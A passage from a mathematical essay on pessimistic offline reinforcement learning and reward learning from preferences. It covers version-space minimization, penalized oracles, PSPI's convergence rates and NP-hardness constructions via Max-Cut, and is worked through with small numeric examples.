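| 7 | −1.25 | 2.99 |

The search converges to a weight of about 7.02 and a score of −1.26, the exact worst value that convex optimization found earlier. The two real wins are therefore compatible with a score as low as about seven imaginary losses would produce.

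For a neural reward model, every row of such a table would require a separate training run. Foster and colleagues avoided repeated full fits even for ensembles of regression trees, a much smaller nonlinear class. They fitted the trees once at the start of each epoch, then kept their structure fixed and used a formula to re-optimize only the predictions in the leaves. This resembles freezing all but the last layer of a network. Their bandit algorithms performed well on 18 datasets, but the tree experiments do not test the full search. Foster and colleagues suggest that the shortcut may explain why a rival method based on resampling the data sometimes did slightly better with trees.

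### A reward that no penalty selects

The search can fail without convexity. Suppose a class contains only three rewards and the slack is 0.6. Let $\ell(r)$ be the excess loss of $r$, meaning how much worse $r$ fits the data than the best fit does.

| Reward | Excess loss | Policy's value | Loss plus value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The version space contains A and B, so the true worst value is 0.9. A penalized search minimizes $\ell(r) + \lambda v(r)$ for some weight $\lambda$, where $v(r)$ is the policy's value under $r$. It selects B over A only if $\lambda$ is above 5, and B over C only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.56. No weight satisfies both, so the search never returns B. Instead, it jumps from A to C as $\lambda$ passes 1. An artificial example with a label of −1 causes the same jump at a different weight.

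A learner who keeps the last fit inside the version space would report a worst value of 1, which is not a valid lower bound. The first fit outside gives 0, a valid bound but much too low. An adversary that could mix rewards would use A with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.6, giving an average loss of exactly 0.6 and an average value of 0.4.

The penalized search can certify this last number. For any $\mu \ge 0$, the quantity

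$$D(\mu) = \min_{r\in\mathcal G}\big[v(r) + \mu\,(\ell(r)-\zeta)\big]$$

is at most the true worst value, because the added term is zero or negative for every reward in the version space. At $\mu=1$ and $\zeta=0.6$, the bracket equals 0.4 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.4 for C, so the lower bound is 0.4. By linear-programming duality, the best choice of $\mu$ always gives the worst value over mixtures. In a convex class this is also the worst value over single rewards, because the average of a mixture belongs to the class and fits at least as well as the mixture's average loss. In other classes it can be lower, as it is here.

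### What the two versions of a cited paper prove

Foster and colleagues also state that $O(1/\alpha)$ oracle calls are enough for nonconvex classes, citing *Active Learning for Cost-Sensitive Classification* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017). Krishnamurthy and colleagues needed the range of plausible costs for each label to decide which labels were worth querying. Their paper has two versions from 2017 with different algorithms, and neither version proves the claim.

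The first version, from March, does not assume convexity. Its algorithm varies both the artificial label and the label's weight. For each label, it runs a binary search over weights, which takes $O(\log(1/\varepsilon))$ calls. It then either stops or shrinks the interval that contains the answer by at least $\varepsilon^2$, so it needs at most about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds and $O(\varepsilon^{-2}\log(1/\varepsilon))$ calls in total.

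The output also has a weaker guarantee than precision $\alpha$. For a slack of $\Delta$, the theorem places the output between the extreme prediction at slack $\Delta$ and the one at slack $4\Delta$, with an additional error of up to $\sqrt3\,\varepsilon$. With the three rewards above, quadrupling the slack to 2.4 admits C, so even with perfect precision the guarantee would allow any output from 0 to 0.9.

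Two later works, *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) and *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), give the number of calls for general classes as $O(\alpha^{-2}\log(1/\alpha))$, which agrees with the March theorem. At a precision of $\alpha = 0.01$ and ignoring constants, this is about 46,000 calls, compared with 100 for $1/\alpha$.

A simpler search does achieve about $1/\varepsilon$ calls, provided that the slack may grow slightly. It tries every label $c$ on a grid from 0 to 1 with spacing $\varepsilon$, and for each one asks the oracle to minimize

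$$\ell(r) + \frac{\zeta}{\varepsilon^2}\,\big(r(x)-c\big)^2.$$

Some label is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the true worst score, and at that label the minimum is at most $\zeta + \zeta/4 = 1.25\,\zeta$. Whenever the minimum is at most $1.25\,\zeta$, the oracle has found a reward whose excess loss is at most $1.25\,\zeta$ and whose score is within $1.12\,\varepsilon$ of the label. Subtracting $\varepsilon/2$ from the lowest such label gives a lower bound on the true worst score. This bound is at most $1.62\,\varepsilon$ below the worst score at slack $1.25\,\zeta$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the procedure takes 101 oracle calls.

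This search finds B in the example if the three values are scores of a single response. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the multiplier $\zeta/\varepsilon^2$ is 60. At a label of 0.9, the objective is 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 49.6 for C, so the oracle returns B. At every lower label on the grid, the minimum of the objective is at least 1, above the limit of 0.75, and the search reports 0.85.

The wider slack matters little, because theorems such as the one for FREEHAND specify the radius only up to a constant. For a single response, a regression oracle therefore nearly solves the problem, even without convexity.

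### The multiplicative-weights method

The November revision of Krishnamurthy and colleagues' paper assumes a convex class from the start. Its version space is harder to search because it contains only functions that fitted well at every earlier round of learning. After $i$ rounds there are $i$ constraints instead of one, and a binary search over a single weight cannot balance them all.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore search over probability distributions on the class. The average loss and the average objective are linear in the distribution, which turns the problem into a very large linear program. To find the lowest prediction for $x$, the algorithm guesses the lowest achievable average of $g(x)^2$ and tests the guess:

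1. Treat the guess as one more constraint, and give every constraint the same weight.
2. Combine the constraints into one weighted sum of squared errors, and call the oracle to minimize it.
3. If even this minimum exceeds the weighted sum of the limits, no distribution satisfies all the constraints, so raise the guess.
4. Otherwise, increase the weights of the constraints that the returned function violates, decrease the others, and return to step 2.
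5. If no contradiction appears after a set number of rounds, the average of the returned functions approximately satisfies every constraint, so lower the guess.

This is the multiplicative-weights method, a standard way to solve large linear programs. The number of oracle calls for precision $\mathrm{TOL}$ is

$$O\!\left(\max\Big\{1,\frac{i^2}{\Delta^2}\Big\}\,\frac{\log(i)\,\log(1/\mathrm{TOL})}{\mathrm{TOL}^4}\right).$$

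At a precision of 0.01, the factor $1/\mathrm{TOL}^4$ is 100 million. For $n$ examples with $K$ possible labels, the total is of order $K(d^3+n^5/d^2)$ up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ measures the complexity of the class. With 1,000 examples and $d=100$, the second term is $10^{11}$ for each label. The algorithm runs in polynomial time if each oracle call does, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind need too much computation for larger problems.

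In their experiments, they used a shortcut that estimates from one small update how much an artificial example would change a prediction. They note that one of its approximations makes the range of predictions narrower than the exact range. In active learning, a narrower range only means asking for fewer labels, but the error is more serious for pessimism because it can put the lower bound above the true worst value.

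Preference learning with a fixed dataset has only one constraint, so it does not need this machinery.

### From one response to a policy's average

The inner minimization finds the lowest possible average score over a policy's many responses. Finding each response's worst score separately would take one search per response, and the resulting bound can be far too low, as in the triangle example, where it is 0 instead of 4/3.

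One can instead sample responses from the policy and add an artificial example for each. The labels need to be very low. For a label of $-Y$, the squared error is

$$(r(x)+Y)^2 = Y^2 + 2Y\,r(x) + r(x)^2,$$

and for large $Y$ the linear term dominates the last one. With weights proportional to $1/Y$, the artificial examples add a penalty that is almost exactly proportional to the average score. Samples from the reference policy get labels of $+Y$, which subtracts their average. For the Bradley–Terry loss, one can add the linear term directly, as Liu and colleagues do. Each weight takes one refit no matter how many responses are in the sample, so for a convex class the average is no harder than a single response.

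For a nonconvex class, however, changing the labels no longer helps. The search over labels would need a penalty on the distance between the average score and a target, $(\bar r - c)^2$. This square contains products of the scores of different responses, but a regression oracle accepts only a separate squared error for each example. Suppose that two responses score 0 and 2 and the target average is 1. The penalty is then zero, but two artificial examples with labels of 1 would each add a squared error of 1. Gradient training could include the squared average in its objective, but that requires more than an ordinary regression oracle provides.

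This leaves the linear penalty, which gives the worst value over mixtures of rewards. In the three-reward example, that value is 0.4 instead of 0.9.

### Why mixtures keep the statistical guarantee

A looser bound of this kind could make the max-min rule too cautious, but it changes FREEHAND's guarantee by at most a constant factor. The likelihood argument behind that guarantee bounds the error of every reward in the class at once. Let $e(r)^2$ be the mean squared error of $r$ in reward differences, on pairs like those in the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $r$ in the class satisfies

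$$e(r)^2 \le \frac{c\,\kappa^2\big(\ell(r)+\log(M/\delta)\big)}{N}$$

for some constant $c$.

The right side is linear in the excess loss $\ell(r)$. If a mixture has an average excess loss of at most $\zeta$, its average squared error therefore obeys the same bound with $\zeta$ in place of $\ell(r)$. The coverage coefficient $C$ limits how much each reward understates the comparator's lead to $C\,e(r)$. Averaging over the mixture gives at most

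$$C\sqrt{\frac{c\,\kappa^2\big(\zeta+\log(M/\delta)\big)}{N}},$$

which has the same form as before. The true reward is still a possible choice for the adversary, so the bound is also valid. Large gaps such as the one between 0.4 and 0.9 can still occur, but only when the data are too few or cover the policy too poorly for the guarantee to exclude them.

A learner with a regression oracle can therefore use penalized fits instead of finding the exact worst reward in the version space, as PSPI and other penalized algorithms for offline reinforcement learning do. If the oracle succeeds on every dataset, including artificial ones, the inner minimization is no longer an obstacle in theory.

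### Why the augmented fit can be hard

The Max-Cut construction shows how strong that assumption about the oracle is. In the triangle example, where the reward is $(w\cdot x)^2$, setting all three weights to 1 fits the real data perfectly. We then add the three two-feature responses that the policy produces, each labeled −1, and give the real examples enough weight to keep every $w_i$ close to 1 or −1.

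With $w=(1,1,1)$, each two-feature response scores 4 and has a squared error of 25, for a total of 75. With $w=(1,1,-1)$, one of these responses still scores 4 but the other two score 0, so the total is $25+1+1=27$. For a general graph, the best augmented fit gives the largest cut. A regression oracle for this class would therefore solve an NP-hard problem, even though the real data alone are trivial to fit.

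Even a single artificial example can make the fit hard. Suppose one response has features of sizes $a_1,\dots,a_n$, and the real data again restrict each $w_i$ to 1 or −1. The response's reward is $(\pm a_1 \pm a_2 \cdots \pm a_n)^2$, which can reach zero only if the sizes split into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether such a split exists is the NP-complete Partition problem. This instance is less troubling than Max-Cut because it is hard only when the sizes have many digits and the answer must be equally precise. Rounding the sizes gives an approximate answer quickly. For an average over $m$ pairs of features, by contrast, even getting within $1/m$ of the correct answer is NP-hard.

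Oracles can also be reliable in two different senses. Hu, Qian and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency*, define an offline estimation oracle by its accuracy on real data. Given independent trajectories from the true environment, it must return a model whose predictions are close to the truth for policies like those that generated the trajectories. They describe such oracles as well understood. Online oracles, by contrast, must handle data that the learner's own choices influence, and they say it remains unclear how to construct these for deep networks.

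A fixed set of comparisons needs only an offline oracle, so this second problem does not arise. But an estimation oracle is not enough for the artificial-example method. In the example with an anecdote and a statistic, a routine that always returns $w=(1,1)$ is perfectly accurate on responses like those in the data, yet it never returns $w=(1,-1)$, which fits equally well and lowers the policy's reward from 4 to 0. Finding the worst reward requires an oracle that minimizes the loss on data no annotator produced, including labels chosen to contradict the current fit.

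Success at ordinary reward modeling is evidence for the first kind of reliability, but much weaker evidence for the second. *Interactive Machine Learning* extends the call counts to neural networks by assuming a regression oracle for them, and leaves how much computation each call takes to future analysis. Gradient training used in place of that oracle may stop at a poor fit to the augmented data. On the triangle, training that starts from $w=(1,1,1)$ can remain near a loss of 75 when 27 is possible, and the learner would then compute a worst value of about 4 instead of 4/3. Subtracting the training error could correct the bound, but that requires knowing how far the fit is from the best possible one.

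## How did the same obstacle arise in offline reinforcement learning?

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed log of past decisions, such as a hospital's treatment records, without trying anything new. Theorists in this field encountered the same inner minimization before researchers in preference learning did. In 2021 they replaced it with a penalized version that can be used in a training loop, and by 2023 they had shown that this change reduces accuracy much less than it first seemed to. They still have no efficient way to do the minimization for neural networks.

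### Logged transitions and value functions

Each entry in the log is a transition, which consists of a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. Reweighting whole logged trajectories is one way to evaluate a new policy, but it needs an enormous amount of data. For example, if the log comes from choosing between two actions at random for 30 steps, only about one trajectory in a billion matches a given deterministic policy.

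Learners therefore usually estimate a value function. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on, with each later reward discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. It is the only function that satisfies the Bellman equation

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',\pi)\big],$$

where $Q^\pi(s',\pi)$ averages over the actions that $\pi$ takes in $s'$. The Bellman error of a candidate function $f$ at $(s,a)$ is the difference between $f(s,a)$ and $\mathbb{E}[r+\gamma f(s',\pi)]$.

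### Lower bounds at every state

Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang proposed an early pessimistic method, PEVI, which works backwards from the last step. At each step it fits a regression that predicts the reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts an uncertainty term from every prediction, and passes the lowered values to the previous step. The shortfall against any comparator is at most twice the sum of these uncertainty terms along the comparator's path. The method needs only ordinary regressions and a formula for the uncertainty, which for linear classes is the inverse-covariance norm.

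Jiang and Xie describe a drawback of subtracting the uncertainty term. The result is usually a function outside the class, and the next regression has to fit targets computed from it. The theory therefore assumes that the class can represent the result of applying the right side of the Bellman equation to any function. For a linear class, this requires the environment's transition probabilities to be linear in the same features.

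Bounding each state's value separately can also make the lower bound on a policy's value far too low. Suppose a policy visits two states equally often, with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and the data have average covariance $\Sigma=\mathrm{diag}(1, 0.01)$. Each state's feature vector has an inverse-covariance norm of about 10, but the policy's mean feature vector, $(1,0)$, has a norm of 1. Any change to the second weight that lowers the value of one state raises the value of the other by the same amount, so no single function attains both lower bounds. Subtracting an uncertainty term at each state therefore lowers the policy's estimated value about ten times as much as necessary.

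### A version space for every policy

Xie and colleagues avoided both problems with a method they called Bellman-consistent pessimism. It lowers only the value of the initial state $s_0$, using functions that approximately satisfy the Bellman equation. This requires estimating each function's Bellman error, which is harder to obtain than a log-likelihood.

The obvious estimate is the average squared difference between $f(s,a)$ and $r+\gamma f(s',\pi)$, but randomness in the next state distorts it. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state that gives a reward of 10 or a state that gives 0, and ignore discounting. The true values are 5 for the action, and 10 and 0 for the two states. Because each next value is 5 away from the average, the true function has a squared difference of 25 at the first step, and it has 0 at the second. A false function with values 5, 7.5 and 2.5 has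 a squared difference of 6.25 at each step. Its total of 12.5 is lower than the true function's 25, and more data would not correct this.

Two independent next states from the same $(s,a)$ would solve this problem, but a log rarely contains them. Xie and colleagues instead subtract an estimate of the noise:

$$\mathcal{E}(f,\pi) = \mathcal{L}(f,f,\pi) - \min_{f'\in\mathcal{F}} \mathcal{L}(f',f,\pi), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f',f,\pi) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f'(s_i,a_i) - r_i - \gamma f(s_i',\pi)\big)^2.$$

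In the example, the best possible prediction at the first step has a squared error of 25 for the true function's target and 6.25 for the false function's. Subtracting these errors leaves the true function with a total of 0, which is now lower than the false function's 6.25.

The correction works only if the class $\mathcal{F}$ contains a good predictor for the target that each member $f$ generates, a condition called Bellman completeness. A larger network may not come closer to meeting it, because every function added to the class also creates a new target to predict. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, lists the combinations of assumptions under which a polynomial amount of data is enough. If the data are separate transitions that cover every policy, a polynomial amount is enough under completeness, but not under the assumption that the class contains every policy's value function. Che leaves computation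 aside, reasoning that running time is irrelevant if a problem already needs too much data.

The corrected estimate contains a minimization, and the regression target depends on the candidate $f$, so checking each new candidate requires a new regression over $\mathcal{F}$. With preference data, by contrast, a learner finds the best fit once and can then check any candidate by evaluating its likelihood.

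The target also depends on the policy, through the actions it would take in $s'$. Suppose that in some state the action "left" pays 1 and "right" pays 0. The state before it is worth 1 to a policy that always goes left and 0 to one that always goes right, so a function can satisfy one policy's Bellman equation and violate the other's. Each policy therefore has its own version space, and the max-min objective is

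$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\; \min_{f\in\mathcal{F}_{\pi,\varepsilon}} f(s_0,\pi), \qquad \mathcal{F}_{\pi,\varepsilon} = \{f\in\mathcal{F} : \mathcal{E}(f,\pi)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

### The guarantee and its computational cost

The guarantee relies on an identity for the error in the initial value. Write $d^\pi$ for the distribution of states and actions that $\pi$ visits, with less weight on later steps. Then

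$$f(s_0,\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\Big[f(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma f(s',\pi)\big]\Big].$$

A function can therefore understate a policy's value only if it has Bellman errors at state-action pairs the policy visits. If the data cover those pairs, the errors also appear in the data, and the version space excludes the function when the errors are large.

Let $C$ be the largest ratio, over all functions in the class, between the mean squared Bellman error along the comparator's path and the same quantity in the data. If the class contains every policy's value function and is Bellman complete, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

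$$J(\pi_c) - J(\hat\pi) \le c\,\frac{V}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $V$ is the largest possible value and $c$ is a constant. As with FREEHAND, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, and the data need to cover only the comparator. If one policy in $\Pi$ generated the whole log, $C$ is 1 for that policy, so the learned policy is at most slightly worse than it. The new factor is $|\Pi|$, the number of policies, which appears because the true value function must stay inside every policy's version space at once. (The theorem's radius is the one that excluded nothing for a network with ten million weights.)

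Xie and colleagues say that finding the policy with the best lower bound "is not computationally tractable". They are referring to the search over policies, and they do not prove a hardness theorem. In 2023, Nguyen-Tang and Arora wrote in *On Sample-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the inner minimization over the version space is also computationally intractable in general, but they did not prove this either. The papers on preference learning describe FREEHAND in much the same way.

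### PSPI

Xie and colleagues also proposed a practical algorithm, Pessimistic Soft Policy Iteration (PSPI). It replaces the constraint with a penalty and the search over policies with a sequence of small updates:

1. Start with a policy $\pi_1$ that chooses every action with equal probability.
2. In round $t$, find the value function $f_t$ in $\mathcal{F}$ that minimizes $f(s_0,\pi_t) + \lambda\,\mathcal{E}(f,\pi_t)$.
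3. Multiply the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$ by $\exp(\eta f_t(s,a))$ and rescale, which gives $\pi_{t+1}$.
4. After $T$ rounds, return a mixture that picks one of the $T$ policies at random before each trajectory and follows it to the end.

Suppose two actions start at 50% each, $f_t$ gives them values of 2 and 1, and $\eta$ is 0.5. The first action's probability then rises to 62%. Small steps matter because $f_t$ is the worst case for $\pi_t$, and the next policy will have a different one. Such updates are known as mirror descent, and a standard result shows that in every state their average loss against any fixed comparator shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$.

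The algorithm can perform the update without a list of policies because it stores the earlier value functions and computes a policy's action probabilities only in the states where it needs them. But each computation takes time proportional to the number of actions, and storing the network for every earlier value function can take a lot of memory.

### How the penalty slowed the proven rate

PSPI's original guarantee is weaker than that of the exact max-min rule. A short calculation shows why, assuming values between 0 and 1 and ignoring constants and the discount factor.

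Let $\varepsilon$ be the sampling error in the estimate $\mathcal{E}$, which is proportional to $1/n$. The true value function of $\pi_t$ has an estimated Bellman error of at most $\varepsilon$. Since $f_t$ minimizes the penalized objective,

$$f_t(s_0,\pi_t) + \lambda\,\mathcal{E}(f_t,\pi_t) \le J(\pi_t) + \lambda\varepsilon.$$

This allows two kinds of error. The value $f_t(s_0,\pi_t)$ may exceed the policy's true value by up to $\lambda\varepsilon$, in which case it is not a valid lower bound. The squared Bellman error of $f_t$ may also be as large as about $1/\lambda$, which adds an error of $1/\sqrt\lambda$. The best balance is at $\lambda = \varepsilon^{-2/3}$, where both errors equal $\varepsilon^{1/3}$, so the total is of order $n^{-1/3}$.

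That is the rate for linear classes. In general, each further round also adds a value function to the formula for the current policy, so the logarithm of the number of possible policies grows in proportion to $T$. The sampling error then becomes $T/n$ instead of $1/n$, and the total error is about

$$\Big(\frac{T}{n}\Big)^{1/3} + \frac{1}{\sqrt T}.$$

More rounds reduce the second term but increase the first. The best choice is $T = n^{2/5}$, which gives $n^{-1/5}$. Linear classes avoid this growth because a sum of linear functions is still linear, so one weight vector describes the policy after any number of rounds.

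### Recovering the faster rate

Nguyen-Tang and Arora showed that most of this loss came from the analysis. They kept the policy update and compared three ways of computing the pessimistic value function: minimizing over a version space, minimizing with a penalty, and sampling from a posterior distribution. With $K$ logged episodes, all three have an error of order $K^{-1/2}$ if the policy class does not grow with the number of rounds.

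The calculation above treats the two errors as if both could be large at once, but they partly cancel. Let $e$ be the root-mean-square Bellman error of $f_t$ on the data. The inequality for $f_t$ gives

$$f_t(s_0,\pi_t) - J(\pi_t) \le \lambda(\varepsilon - e^2),$$

so the minimization selects a function with a large Bellman error only if its initial value is correspondingly low. Apart from the $1/\sqrt T$ term, the shortfall against the comparator is then at most

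$$\sqrt C\,e + \lambda(\varepsilon-e^2) \;\le\; \lambda\varepsilon + \frac{C}{4\lambda},$$

whatever $e$ is. At the best $\lambda$, this equals $\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$, which is of order $n^{-1/2}$.

The best $\lambda$ depends on the coverage coefficient $C$, which the learner usually does not know. Setting $\lambda = 1/(2\sqrt\varepsilon)$, as if $C$ were 1, gives a bound of $\tfrac{1+C}{2}\sqrt\varepsilon$. For $C=100$ that is $50.5\sqrt\varepsilon$, compared with $10\sqrt\varepsilon$ for the best $\lambda$. The version-space method still needs a radius, but it has no $\lambda$ to set, so its bound automatically matches the one for the best $\lambda$.

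If the policy class does grow with $T$, the sampling term becomes $\sqrt{T/K}$, and balancing it against $1/\sqrt T$ gives $K^{-1/4}$.

| Method and analysis | Policy class of fixed size | Policy class that grows with each round | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact max-min rule (2021) | $n^{-1/2}$ | Not applicable | 4 times as much |
| PSPI (2021) | $n^{-1/3}$ | $n^{-1/5}$ | 8 or 32 times as much |
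| All three methods (2023) | $K^{-1/2}$ | $K^{-1/4}$ | 4 or 16 times as much |

All of these rates assume that the learner performs the inner step exactly in every round.

### Posterior sampling with a pessimistic prior

An ordinary posterior draw rarely gives the worst plausible function. Nguyen-Tang and Arora correct for this by multiplying the prior by

$$\exp\big(-\lambda f(s_1,\pi_t)\big),$$

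where $s_1$ is the initial state. This makes functions with a low initial value exponentially more likely. The likelihood decreases exponentially with the squared error in the Bellman equation, and a normalizing factor removes the effect of noise in the next state. Their guarantee averages over the random draws but holds for any fixed environment that meets the assumptions. An earlier result for posterior sampling held only on average over environments drawn from the prior.

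In the Max-Cut construction, the pessimistic prior multiplies the probability of a split by $e^{4\lambda/m}$ for each extra edge the split cuts. With $n$ vertices, $m$ edges and $\lambda = mn/4$, this factor is $e^n$, which far exceeds the number of splits, $2^n$. A draw from the prior would then almost certainly be a maximum cut.

Exact sampling from this distribution must also be hard, since a fast sampler would solve Max-Cut. Nguyen-Tang and Arora assume one oracle for sampling and another for computing the expectation in the normalizing factor. They suggest gradient-based samplers or ensembles of networks as approximations.

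### Why the linear case is a convex quadratic program

For linear value functions, the inner minimization has an exact and fast solution. Write $f(s,a) = \theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$. Let $\phi_i$ be the features of the $i$th logged state and action, and $\phi_i'$ the average features of the actions that $\pi$ would take in the next state. Define

$$\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^\top, \qquad A = \frac1n\sum_i \phi_i(\phi_i - \gamma\phi_i')^\top, \qquad b = \frac1n\sum_i r_i\phi_i.$$

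The minimization over $f'$ is ordinary least squares. Subtracting its result leaves only the part of the error that the features can express:

$$\mathcal{E}(\theta) = (A\theta - b)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(A\theta-b).$$

This is a convex quadratic function of $\theta$, and the initial value $\theta\cdot\phi_0$ is linear, where $\phi_0$ contains the policy's average features in $s_0$. PSPI's inner step is therefore a convex quadratic program. If $A$ is invertible, the version space is an ellipsoid centered on $\hat\theta = A^{-1}b$, and the lowest initial value is

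$$\hat\theta\cdot\phi_0 - \sqrt{\varepsilon\;\phi_0^\top\big(A^\top\Sigma^{-1}A\big)^{-1}\phi_0}.$$

This is the formula for linear rewards with a different matrix.

For preference data, any convex reward class gives a convex problem, but value functions need more than a convex class. Suppose the only logged transition leads from a state with value $w$ to one with value $2w$, with no reward and $\gamma = 0.9$. All true values are zero, so $w=0$ is correct. Repeated regression, a common way to estimate value functions, multiplies $w$ by 1.8 in every round and diverges. The estimated Bellman error is $(w-1.8w)^2 = 0.64w^2$, which is convex and minimized at the correct value, $w=0$.

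If $w$ is restricted to the interval from 0 to 1 for both $f$ and $f'$, the target at $w=1$ is 1.8, but the best available prediction is 1, the same as the candidate's own. The whole error is therefore subtracted as noise, and the estimate is zero. Between the two ends, the estimate rises to about 0.25. At a radius of 0.1, the version space is two separate intervals, roughly from 0 to 0.40 and from 0.93 to 1, even though the class is convex. This happens because Bellman completeness fails. Jiang and Xie keep the linear problem convex by using the quadratic formula above and adding any limits on the weights as separate constraints.

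Zhou's *Bi-Level Offline Policy Optimization with Limited Exploration* avoids this problem by averaging weighted Bellman errors without squaring them. It keeps the value functions for which this average is close to zero under every allowed weighting. Noise in the next state cancels in the average, so the method does not need completeness. The average is also linear in the value function, so the version space is convex whenever the class of value functions is. However, the method requires a second class of functions for the weights, and it keeps a false value function if no allowed weighting reveals its errors. In practice, Zhou replaces the exact constraint with a penalty and adversarial training.

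### The worst-case value function as an oracle

Jiang and Xie treat the routine that finds the worst-case value function as an oracle. PSPI calls this routine once per round, so it is oracle-efficient. They note that it runs fully efficiently for linear classes, but say its feasibility in general is unclear.

For neural networks, the routine has to minimize over $f$ while a second network is trained to find the best prediction $f'$. Jiang and Xie report some successes with such nested training but say it can be difficult to tune. A well-known implementation by Ching-An Cheng and colleagues (2022) uses ordinary value updates instead, so the guarantee no longer holds. When an environment has a fixed number of steps, these updates determine the values of later steps before fitting the earlier ones, so pessimism about the initial state has little influence on the later values.

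The Max-Cut construction shows that the routine can be hard even without the second network. Its responses $e_i$ and $e_i+e_j$ become the actions in a problem with one state and one step, and the log contains only the actions $e_i$, each with a reward of 1. Because there is no next state, the class is Bellman complete as long as it contains the true reward. PSPI starts with the uniform policy, whose value is a constant plus a multiple of the number of uncut edges. Although PSPI avoids an explicit search over policies, its first inner step is already NP-hard for large enough $\lambda$.

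PSPI's update works only for small, finite sets of actions and for policies built from value functions. Li, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent*, extend the guarantees to large or continuous sets of actions and to policies with their own parameters, such as separate networks. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) gives an algorithm for one linear setting where exploration is allowed, and the algorithm needs only standard regression and the evaluation of value functions. The paper notes that for several broader families of problems solvable with a moderate amount of data, "computationally efficient algorithms remain unknown in general".

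### Is one minimization enough?

A learner could estimate $Q^*$, the value function of the best policy, and so need only one version space instead of one for every policy. It would find the function in that space with the lowest initial value, then take the action with the highest value under that function in each state. This requires one inner minimization and no outer search.

*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) shows that this shortcut can choose badly. Suppose there are two actions, and one plausible function gives them values of 1 and 0 while another gives them 0.49 and 0.51. The shortcut selects the second function because its highest value is lower, and so takes the second action. If the first function is true, this loses 1 relative to the best action. The max-min rule takes the first action and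 loses at most 0.02.

They also prove that more computation cannot always solve the problem. They construct environments in which the function class has only four functions, contains $Q^*$ and is Bellman complete, and the data cover the best policy well. Even so, if the best action is only slightly better than the next best, the number of samples any method needs can grow with the square root of the number of states. Their own decision rule avoids this only under further conditions. It solves a game between a distribution over policies and every environment compatible with the version space, so it again requires optimizing over policies.

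The shortcut does work when the objective includes a suitable penalty for moving away from a reference policy, such as the KL penalty common in language-model training. The error, measured on the penalized objective, is then of order $n^{-1/2}$ under Bellman completeness and coverage of the best policy. The bound contains a factor of

$$3\Big(1+\frac{4H}{\alpha}\Big)\Big(1+\frac{H^3}{\alpha}\Big)$$

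for $H$ steps and a penalty coefficient of $\alpha$. With one step and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is about 5,100, so the bound may need a very large dataset to be useful. The same techniques give the first sample bound for Conservative Q-Learning, a widely used offline algorithm, with general function classes. None of this makes the single remaining minimization convex for a neural network.

### What is simpler with preference data

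Preference learning avoids most complications specific to value functions. For a language model, the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token, so the transitions are known and only the reward is uncertain. The loss is an ordinary likelihood that does not depend on the policy.

| | Value functions from logged transitions | Rewards from comparisons, known transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of fit | Bellman error, with its own minimization | Log-likelihood |
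| Version spaces | One for each policy | One for all policies |
| Radius | Grows with the number of policies | Does not depend on the policies |
| Convex class | Convex problem only under further conditions | Always a convex problem |
| Neural network of fixed size | Not convex in general | Not convex in general |

Both fields share the obstacle in the last row. FREEHAND's inner minimization is hard because of the reward class alone, since it involves no nested regression or noise from the next state.

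Jiang and Xie show that PSPI's policy update keeps its guarantee in this simpler setting, where the learner has an oracle for the worst member of a set of environments, if the members differ only in their rewards. The argument adds up gains and losses over the rounds in each state that the comparator visits. This works because, with fixed transitions, the comparator visits each state with the same frequency in every round. The argument fails if the worst-case transitions can change between rounds.

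A learner with such an oracle could therefore apply PSPI's loop to FREEHAND's version space. That version space does not depend on the policies, so extra rounds do not increase the sampling error, and the trade-off that led to $n^{-1/5}$ disappears. With $T$ inner minimizations, the result would come within order $1/\sqrt T$ of the exact max-min value.

Preference learning loses much of this advantage when the transitions are unknown, as in robotics. Kang and Oh's main algorithm therefore searches over value functions, which brings errors in the Bellman equation back into its inner problem.

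## How much of the difficulty lies in searching over policies?

The outer step of the max-min rule is to choose the policy whose worst case is best. If only the rewards are unknown and the problem is small enough to write out as a table, a single linear program finds this policy. The problem can become NP-hard if the learner measures losses against the best policy for each reward, or does not know how the environment responds to actions. For language models, a formula for the best policy under a given reward replaces much of the search over policies, but the inner minimization over rewards remains.

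### A linear program for the cautious policy

Suppose a decision process has a finite list of states and actions. The learner knows the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$, and the probability $p_0(s)$ of starting in $s$. Each policy has visit frequencies $d(s,a)$, the expected number of times it takes $a$ in $s$, with later visits discounted by $\gamma$ per step. These satisfy

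$$\sum_a d(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a} P(s'|s,a)\,d(s,a) \quad\text{for every } s', \qquad d \ge 0.$$

Conversely, every solution of these equations gives the visit frequencies of the policy that takes each action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $d(s,a)$. The possible visit frequencies therefore form a polytope, a convex set bounded by linear constraints.

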